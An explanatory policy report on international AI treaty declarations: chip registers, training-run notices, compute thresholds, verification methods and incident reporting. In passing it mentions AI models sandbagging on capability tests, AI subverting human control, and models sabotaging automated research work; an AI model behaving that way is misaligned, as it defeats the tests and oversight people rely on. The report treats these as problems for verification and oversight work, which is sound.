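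Three proposals describe in some detail what states could declare about frontier AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes confidential declarations and six layers of methods for checking them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with companies reporting to their own governments, which could later share some of the information. The proposals differ in scale because they have different aims.

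| | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Support whatever rules states agree on | Assure governments that nobody is secretly training a frontier model |
| Chips and data centres | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Clusters with the power of thousands of advanced chips | Transfers of advanced chips; large data centres |
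| Training runs | Report above 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24 | Runs that use thousands of chips for months | Notice of frontier runs, above about 10^26 FLOP |
| Other uses of the chips | Continuous monitoring on site | Declarations that cover all large-scale use | Anonymised usage reports; notice of large foreign cloud jobs |
| Timing | Before each run; chip register every 90 days | At intervals the states choose | Before each run; usage reports continuously |

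### Chips

A chip register would record the type and number of chips, their serial numbers, owner and location, and how they are connected. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have to submit one within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but the register would probably include many universities and ordinary companies.

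Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if a fast enough connection linked them, so an owner couldn't avoid the register just by spreading them out. Governments would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until someone certified their destruction, so a government couldn't write off working chips as scrap.

Buyers know where their chips are now, while manufacturers and sellers know how many they shipped and to whom. Belfield would start with the manufacturers and sellers. He thinks a basic registry could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list suits an agreement among the United States and its allies, but a treaty that included China would also need reports from Chinese chip companies such as Huawei.

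The register would show other states the most computation a country could perform. For example, 200,000 declared H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year. It would not show whether the chips were used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather.

### Data centres

A data centre form could also list the site's coordinates, operator, power supply and main customers, and the shares of its computing used for training, running finished models and other work. The operator can supply most of this. But a cloud company that rents out 20,000 chips may know only who the customer is and how long the chips were busy, so the customer would have to report what it used them for.

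Another state could use the coordinates to find the site on satellite images, or to aim a missile at it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that risk but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Baker and colleagues also consider information about who owns computing power much less sensitive than information about its use.

Belfield's usage reports would show an auditor whether chips were busy but not what they were computing. If 100,000 chips at one site worked together for a month and nobody had given notice of a training run, the auditor would have reason to ask why. There might be an innocent explanation, because running a popular chatbot can also keep that many chips busy.

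Declarations of use under the six-layer framework would resolve this question but reveal far more, including the training code, the training and usage data, and the model's weights, which a rival could copy and run. Baker and colleagues therefore want this material to stay inside secure computers that release little more than a finding on whether the company complied. Much of the technology this requires does not exist yet.

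### Training runs

A form for training runs could be much shorter. Suppose a developer called Larkfield plans to train a model in early 2028.

| Field | Larkfield's answer |
|---|---|
| Site and chips | One declared data centre, 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Planned dates | 5 January to 5 February 2028 |
| Planned compute | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Model and data | 900 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens |
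| Earlier models used | None |
| Further training planned | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, from 10 February |
| Safety tests planned | Biology, hacking and autonomous operation, halfway through and at the end |

Larkfield would know all of this before starting the run, because it has to reserve the chips and prepare the data. Some of the fields can also be checked against one another. Multiplying the chips' speed by the length of the run gives about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and so does the formula of six operations per parameter per token. If the two results differed by a factor of ten, someone would have made a mistake or left something out.

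Proposals for licensing systems would require more disclosure. *Certified Safe* (2024) would require a developer to submit the model's full design, its training data and the exact number of operations, and to mark what it considered proprietary. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical staff would get supervised access to all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Inspectors may need the code to decide whether a run is allowed, but a state doesn't need it if it only wants to know who is training a very large model, where and when.

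Even the number of operations needs a definition. Chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. One government might report the number of 8-bit operations, while another converts them to half as many 16-bit operations. Scher and colleagues count whichever figure is higher. A treaty would also need to combine the operations from all stages of training. Otherwise, if the reporting threshold were 10^26 operations, a company could split a run of 1.4 × 10^26 into two of 7 × 10^25 and report neither.

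### Notice before a run

100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent utilisation, reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If governments reported each year's runs by 31 March of the next year, as they do for chemical production, Larkfield's run would first appear in a report due on 31 March 2029, nearly 14 months after it ended. Reports every 90 days would be better, but a 29-day run that began just after one report could still finish two months before the next.

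Counting the reporting deadline from when a run crosses the threshold doesn't help much either. A million chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days, so even with a one-week deadline, the developer could finish the run before the report was due. Other states would need notice before the run starts to be able to respond while it is still under way.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to report past activities and declare planned ones, and an AI treaty could do the same. A government might declare its companies' plans once a year, confirm each run 30 days before it starts, and report the actual compute when it ends. The notice rules would have to allow for changes, since developers stop and restart runs when something goes wrong, and a 30-day wait after every fault would leave very expensive chips idle. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body would approve a set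 of small modifications in advance.

There would be few notices if the threshold stayed near the frontier. Belfield expected that only a few companies would be capable of frontier runs and that each would carry out one or two a year. But rivals would learn from each notice that a new model was coming, perhaps months before its release, and might speed up their own work.

Facts that change more slowly need less frequent reports. A data centre takes months or years to build, so an update every 90 days, with separate notice of large chip transfers, would probably be enough.

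### The smallest cluster worth declaring

The same arithmetic shows how large a cluster must be to complete a run of a given size, again at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips to finish in 30 days | In 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 10^24 | 960 | 320 | 80 |
| 10^25 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10^26 | 96,000 | 32,000 | 7,900 |

A treaty that covers only training runs above 10^26 FLOP could exempt clusters of a few hundred chips. A threshold of about 5,000 chips would leave some margin to account for developers willing to train for more than a year. In the six-layer framework, "large-scale" means thousands of chips working for several months. Five thousand chips working for 90 days perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 1,500 times the MIRI draft's reporting threshold.

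Sixteen chips can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. They would pass the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which shortens these times to about a week and about two years, respectively. So the owner of an unregistered cluster of this size could easily carry out a run that the treaty requires them to report, but a banned run, which the register is mainly meant to prevent, would take years.

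A company might also divide its chips among several sites, each just below the threshold. Baker and colleagues would count chips in many locations as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. The government would then need to know who controls each owner, since two companies with different names may have the same parent.

### Finished models and their test results

For a finished model, the form could give the total compute from all stages of training, the earlier models it was built from, who can use it, the safeguards in place, and its results on an agreed set of tests. Developers hold most of this information, and government AI safety institutes hold some results from their own tests. Test results would help another state judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, which the compute total cannot show.

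Test results mean little unless states also report how the test was run. A model that solves a hacking task in 10 per cent of attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. One government could therefore honestly report 10 per cent and another 65 per cent for the same model. The form would have to include the version of the test, the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and how much computing it could use per answer.

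Governments disagree more about when to share such results than about their value, because a result can reveal which company has a model worth stealing. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that if safety institutes share results abroad before a model's release, valuable information may leak to competitors and companies may stop cooperating. But *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends sharing early signs of dangerous capabilities before deployment, as soon as someone identifies them. A government could partly address both concerns by reporting the level a model reached in each area without sharing the test questions or the model's answers.

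Companies also use some of their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests reporting test scores for such models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A treaty that required results only on release would leave the same gap for internal models as the EU's AI Act does.

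### AI that does AI research

Developers increasingly use their own models to write code, design experiments and check results. Other states have reason to want to know how much of this work the models do, because it could speed up progress so much that last year's declarations would be no guide to this year's models. It could also leave developers' staff less able to notice when a model makes a mistake or sabotages the work.

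Charnock and colleagues propose questions that would fit on a form:

- On which kinds of task does the company use AI?
- Do the models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- What share of the computing for running models internally goes to models used for AI research and similar sensitive work?

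*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) identifies four measures that companies could report confidentially to governments: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts human control, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. If a developer spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers, its capital share is 80 per cent. A rise to 95 per cent might mean that AI was replacing researchers, or only that the company had bought a lot of chips. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several measures together.

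Of the five subjects, this one would be the hardest to put into a treaty, because only the company holds the data and much of it depends on judgement, such as which decisions count as high-stakes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish figures on automation, but none of these figures measures how well staff understand the work. Neither company has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits. A treaty could require the figures anyway, and a few years of comparable reports might help governments choose a level.

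Disclosure also has risks. If a company publicly reported that it had moved much of its compute to internal research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same, and a rival government might react even more strongly. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the figures for a whole industry, but a combined total conceals an individual company's figure only if there are enough companies. If a country had a single frontier developer, the national total would be that developer's figure.

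### Why a fixed compute threshold loses meaning

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 after roughly two years. After about 18 months, 16 chips running for a year could match the results of a 10^24 FLOP training run today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own, according to the same research.

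Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. *Beyond Training* (2026), summarising work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to produce a model with frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or let it use unusually large amounts of compute when answering. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which transfers much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Declaring which earlier models a developer had used would reveal some of these shortcuts, but only if the new model had to be reported.

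States could also declare the compute used to run models, which can exceed the compute used to train them. Processing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens matches its training compute after processing about 45 trillion. At a trillion tokens a day, that takes about 45 days. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about four operations for running models to one for training them, and recommends including both in any measure of a model's performance. A treaty could include both by requiring a separate yearly figure for the total compute used to run each model. Adding this figure to the training total would be unwise, because a weak but popular model would eventually cross any threshold.

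Governments could disagree about whether to raise or lower an outdated threshold. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. After two years, a threshold of 10^26 would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^27 to keep covering only the frontier, but fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 to keep covering models with the same dangerous capability. These thresholds differ by a factor of 144, so a treaty has to specify whether it tracks the leading developers or a particular danger. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it affects only a few systems, whereas Scher and colleagues worry about any model past a certain capability, including older ones.

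### Compute, capability or size of developer

The main argument for a compute trigger is that a developer can calculate the compute before training, while nobody can confidently predict what the finished model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly and use compute only because they can't. Two governments can also calculate compute in the same way, and a compute threshold exempts the many companies that train small models from filing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that capability tests can miss dangers nobody has thought to test for.

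Critics reply that compute is the wrong thing to measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A narrow model trained on biological data might be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute used to train a harmless chatbot. A reporting trigger based on capability would cover only the biological model.

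But a capability trigger works only after someone has trained and tested the model, and the tests are unreliable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that small changes in a question's wording can significantly change the score. It also describes researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but that passing doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. Answering questions about viruses is much easier than helping a novice make one. A duty triggered by bad results would also give companies a reason to test less thoroughly, unless the treaty required the tests as well.

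A treaty could instead apply to developers above a set size, measured by research spending or by the number of chips they control. A large developer would then report on all its important work, including internal models, fine-tuning and automated research, without having to determine whether each project crossed a reporting threshold. Size is also easier to measure than capability and changes more slowly. Revenue would be a poor measure, because a state laboratory or a new company funded by investors may have almost none. Any measure of size would miss a small team that built a dangerous model cheaply.

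*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. A treaty could use all three triggers, because each suits a different declaration. The number of chips a developer controls could determine who files regular reports, planned compute which training runs need advance notice, and test results which finished models need a fuller report. A developer with too few chips to file regular reports would still have to report a very large run or a dangerous test result. Using three triggers would take more work than using one, but a developer could no longer avoid reporting by evading a single trigger.

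### Revising the thresholds

Treaty proposals disagree even on how much training compute should bring a model under their rules. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Sixteen chips would pass the lowest in less than two days. Scholefield and colleagues also found different schedules for revising the thresholds. One draft treaty has governments review its threshold in Geneva at least once a year, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

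Governments are unlikely to renegotiate a treaty often enough to keep a compute threshold up to date. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 22 years to amend their lists of chemicals for the first time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a two-year delay leaves a threshold nine times too high for the capability it was meant to cover. Most practical options therefore let someone change the threshold without a new treaty, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act.

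Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto that approval. If either country benefited from the old threshold, it could restore it by withholding its approval. Changes would be harder to block if they stayed in force unless most members voted against them, but powerful states may refuse to join on those terms.

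An automatic rule could update the reporting threshold without repeated votes. For example, governments could report every run that used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run declared in the previous year. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26 FLOP. However, the threshold would rise with the largest runs even as more efficient training made smaller runs more dangerous. A state could also raise everyone's threshold, including its own, by declaring one enormous run. A fixed upper limit on the threshold would reduce both problems.

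*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using capability tests to adjust a compute threshold, not to replace it. If models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP had abilities previously seen only above 10^26, the technical body would have grounds to lower the threshold. To detect this, it would need test results from some models below the threshold, which governments would have to supply either voluntarily or from a random sample.

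The tests also go out of date. Charnock and colleagues recommend RE-Bench, which tests AI research, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming, but note that the most capable models may soon score close to the maximum. Once every frontier model scores 95 per cent, the scores no longer show which one is more capable. If a treaty named particular tests in its main text, states would have to amend it to replace them, so the names belong in an annex that the technical body can update.

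## How far AI declarations could be checked

If a government declares a data centre with 100,000 chips and one large training run, other states would want to check that the site carried out the run as described (correctness) and that the government left out no other work or chips (completeness). Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state needs to evade only one of these checks and will probably choose the weaker one.

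### Counting chips from the factory onwards

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends checking whether declarations are complete by tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A developer might spread a training run over many small sites, but it would still need the chips, and few factories can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

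The accounting would resemble the IAEA's balance for plutonium:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips destroyed − chips found at declared sites

Factories would report the chips they shipped, buyers would report those they received, and inspectors would check a random sample at every stage until the chips were destroyed. Because chips can be counted exactly, errors would come from the records rather than from measurement. Some sales would go unreported, clerks would mistype serial numbers, and many chips would predate the register. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps trace many of these older chips.

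Inspectors can confirm where chips are by visiting, counting them and installing cameras. Chips could also show roughly where they are by answering signals from servers around the world. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. This would spare governments some visits, but it relies on each chip signing its replies with a secret key, which current chips may not protect from a determined government.

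Suppose factories have made 10 million chips, each as powerful as an H100, and the records are uncertain by 1 per cent. Up to 100,000 chips could be missing without anyone being able to prove it. If one organisation had all of them, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. More probably, the chips would be broken, miscounted or scattered among thousands of owners, but the records alone can't show which.

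### How many chips are missing now

The real stock is larger. According to the research group Epoch AI's article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of these were running. One per cent of the total sold is about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

Outside estimates are less accurate than that. Epoch AI works out sales largely from company revenue, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, according to its *Methodology*. In April 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated its total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, according to its *Changelog*. It had failed to subtract some of the software company Oracle's chips from the category for "other" owners.

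A treaty register would start from better information, since manufacturers know what they have shipped. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If those five kept perfect records, the 200,000 missing H100-equivalents would have to be among the 5.8 million held by other owners, an error of about 3.4 per cent in that group.

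Chip smuggling suggests that errors of this size are realistic. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

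Two of the alleged cases each involve more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a single operation could in principle supply the missing cluster in the example. In one, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A treaty would need the same comparison of shipments with stock. In this case, the comparison doesn't show where the other roughly 50,000 chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them reached China.

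Trade statistics also point to smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Such mismatches often have innocent causes, but Epoch AI considers this one consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

These chips reached China in violation of American export controls, not a treaty. Selling them is legal inside China, so if China joined a treaty, its government could probably find and declare many of them. But if it chose to omit them from its declaration, the manufacturers' records might not show that they were in China.

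The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the percentage error stays the same, it could conceal a larger cluster each year.

### Data centres that nobody declared

Electricity use could help reveal a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Together they would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*), before the overheads of servers and buildings. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents need roughly 67 megawatts. A grid operator would notice a new customer of that size, but some factories use as much, so the amount of power alone would not identify a cluster.

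The evidence is much weaker if the owner splits the cluster across sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would draw only about 3.3 megawatts apiece. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

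Infrared satellite images can show a data centre's heat, but Baker and colleagues treat satellite evidence only as a supplement because a government can disguise or conceal a building. However, hiding a data centre takes more effort and more contractors than building one openly, so there are more potential witnesses.

Outsiders can learn a good deal about sites they know of. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Krawec proposes a public database of company announcements, research papers, patents, leaks and chip shipments. She considers this highly feasible because no government or company has to agree to it. She thinks compulsory hardware inventories are much less feasible for now because no international body has the power to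 demand them.

Insiders are another source of information, because developing a frontier model takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors credited by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google DeepMind for Gemini. Builders, maintenance staff, chip suppliers and accountants might also notice an undeclared site.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so an employer can't tell which employees reported something. Employees could also read the parts of a declaration that concern their own work, in a supervised room where nobody else can see the screen. Paying a reward only after independent confirmation would discourage false accusations.

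All this could start soon, but nobody knows how well it would work against a state that chose a small, loyal team and watched it closely. The team could also shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### Testing a declared training run

Correctness is easier to test, because inspectors know which site to visit. Larkfield, the invented developer, has declared a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors can count the chips and check them for tampering, but an idle chip looks much like a busy one, so they also need records of what the chips did.

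Over 90 days the site has 216 million chip-hours available. Larkfield accounts for them like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 74 |
| Further training | 21 |
| Answering customers' questions | 106 |
| Maintenance and idle time | 9 |
| Unexplained | 6 |

At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips could have performed about 9 × 10^24 operations in the unexplained hours, less than a tenth of what another 10^26-operation run would need. Scher and Thiergart expect a data centre to demonstrate compliance in this way, by showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

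If Larkfield rents the chips, inspectors can compare what it reports with what the cloud company reports. Ownership records alone wouldn't be enough to show how many chips a developer uses. For example, Google owns the chips that Google DeepMind uses, but it also uses chips for other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* can only estimate that DeepMind's share at the end of 2025 was between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

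Larkfield could still have labelled secret training as customer traffic. To test the labels, inspectors could re-run part of the declared work. Larkfield would save copies of its model at intervals during training. The inspectors would pick an interval at random and repeat the training from the copy saved at its start, using the declared code and data on a computer both sides trust. They would then compare the result with the next saved copy. If 5 per cent of the intervals were falsely declared, checking 60 at random would give about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. For a run with 10,000 intervals, those checks would take 0.6 per cent of the original compute.

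The results may not match exactly even if Larkfield is honest, because chips round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Inspectors would have to accept near matches or require methods that always give the same result. Baker and colleagues think it is feasible to get exactly the same results when re-running a finished model. They also warn that a developer might fabricate records that pass a simple re-run, so inspectors would need further tests, some of which researchers have not yet developed.

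Re-running can confirm work that Larkfield declared, but it can't show that the chips did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, inspectors could measure the chips' power use with sensors and compare it with what the declared work should have needed. They could also tap the network and sample the data passing between chips. A network tap would reveal more than a power meter, but only if the data is unencrypted or the company shares the key.

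Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips instead of analysing the data they carry. Groups of perhaps 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the site. Answers to customers would still pass easily, since each is only a few kilobytes of text. Groups training a model together, however, would have to exchange updates to its parameters, and one full set for a 900-billion-parameter model takes about 1.8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The limit would therefore make a large training run very slow, although better methods of distributed training could make it less effective.

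### Which methods are ready

Only the methods that rely on people are close to ready, as the assessments by Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart show.

| Method | What it could test | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips are where the state says they are | Usable almost immediately if states grant access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Most claims, including completeness | Little preparation needed; effectiveness uncertain |
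| Limits on connections between chips | Whether a site could carry out large-scale training | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Partial re-running | Whether declared work took place | Needs a computing site both sides trust and better tests for forged records |
| Power and other sensors | Whether a declared site did undeclared work | Unsolved analytical problems; perhaps millions of devices to install |
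| Network taps | Whether a declared site did undeclared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | What the chips computed | One version might take less than two years to design and test |
| Security features inside AI chips | What the chips computed | Severe security problems; states might have to replace existing chips |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could do so after five years of serious effort. This would require purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a jointly checked data centre for confidential analysis. Among experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic thought verification hardware could reach production at scale with two years of work and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic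 thought it was impossible.

The pessimists can point to the poor security record of existing chips. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers often can't fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is a strong argument for putting verification equipment in separate devices.

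Some of the technology has been tested in small trials. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran confidential safety tests on chips with built-in security features. Because the participants were cooperating, the pilot provides little evidence of how well the features would withstand a hostile government.

### Activities that leave little trace

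All these methods work best for activities that keep thousands of chips busy for months. Discovering a more efficient way to train models may take only small experiments, and the method can fit in a short file. Inspectors could find every chip in a country without learning that its next training run would achieve three times as much with the same compute.

Further training of an existing model is also hard to detect. Suppose Larkfield trained its model further, using 10^24 operations, about 1 per cent of the original compute, to make it better at hacking. This would take the whole site seven hours, or about 700,000 chip-hours, far fewer than the 6 million that Larkfield could not explain. Baker and colleagues think that power sensors would probably miss activity on this scale, and that only network taps or features inside the chips might detect it.

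A finished model also takes up very little space. The parameters of Larkfield's model would fit on a 2-terabyte drive, which cost about $90 in 2024. A state that hid a copy would need chips to run it, but far fewer than training required.

Even with an accurate compute figure, inspectors couldn't tell a harmless chatbot from a model trained on virology, so they would also have to test the models. A developer could then submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Secure hardware could in principle confirm that the tested model is the one in use, but it could not improve the tests. In 2026, AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, according to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's research. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during a test, among the open problems.

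### Protecting secrets during inspections

Inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to steal a model. Coe and Vaynman described the same dilemma for weapons inspections. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even the location or size of a data centre can reveal strategically sensitive information.

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors need only an answer and don't have to see the data behind it. In one design from Baker and colleagues, a test computer stands in a sealed room. To ensure it can trust the result, the inspecting side supplies the chips and guards them against tampering. The inspected side controls the outer room and everything that leaves it, so it can limit the output to a verdict such as "pass" or "fail". Larkfield's weights contain about 14 trillion bits, and a yes-or-no verdict reveals only one. Even thousands of verdicts could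 not leak the whole model, though carefully chosen tests might still extract a small secret.

Confidential computing offers a similar arrangement without the sealed room. Both sides approve a program, and the chip runs it on encrypted data and reveals only the result. Recent AI chips have versions of this feature, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would be secure against every state.

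The sensors and network taps could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, openly published designs that both sides inspect. Engineers would take apart a random sample of the devices, and none of the devices would have an internet connection. These precautions are easier to apply to a power meter than to a modern processor, but a power meter provides less evidence about the computation.

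Fixed tests protect secrets best, but they can't follow up an unexpected result. Human inspectors can, but they learn more secrets as they investigate. An AI inspector might be able to investigate and still protect secrets, since its memory could be erased afterwards, but nobody yet knows whether one would be reliable enough. Checking how a company runs its chatbot can also expose its customers, because the company has to keep their conversations for inspectors to re-run. Keeping conversations for only a few days, or storing only a small random sample, would reduce the exposure but not remove it.

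Military work is the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain "limited" even after five years of serious effort, partly because a state would have to reveal how its weapons behave. They are more hopeful about data centres that do secret work, if the confidential hardware proves trustworthy. They also advise governments to keep AI infrastructure away from other sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors counting chips don't see anything else.

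States could instead exempt military data centres from inspection, which might make a treaty easier to sign. But an exempt site with 100,000 chips could do as much undeclared training as the 100,000 missing chips in the accounting example. Limiting the number of chips at exempt sites would reduce that risk, and inspectors could enforce the limit by counting chips as they entered and left, without seeing what the chips computed.

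## How states could report AI incidents to one another

Reporting every 90 days would be too slow if a foreign company's AI agent broke into a government's computers. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, often over the internet.) Treaties on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks require governments to send a notification whenever a certain kind of event occurs, rather than on a fixed schedule.

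A missing accident notification is harder to notice than a missing periodic report. The WTO's secretariat knows on 1 July which members have not filed the subsidy notifications due the day before. Nobody can similarly list the governments that failed to notify an accident, because most have no accident to notify in a given year, and from outside a year with a concealed accident can look like a year without one.

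### Nuclear accidents

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. By September governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The duty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's radiological safety. The government must notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith". It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and follow up with anything that could help others protect people, such as weather data and measurements of the release. Each party names a contact point reachable at all hours.

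The convention sets no deadline in hours, and in practice the government of the country where the accident happened decides whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that forms in nuclear reactors. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported one. *Airborne Concentrations and Chemical Considerations of Radioactive Ruthenium from an Undeclared Major Nuclear Release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses spent fuel. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to endanger health, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report even a large release.

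### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, set tighter deadlines. Officials must assess an urgent event within 48 hours of hearing about it. If it may be an international emergency, they must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require a notification. For most other events, officials answer four questions:

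- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify.

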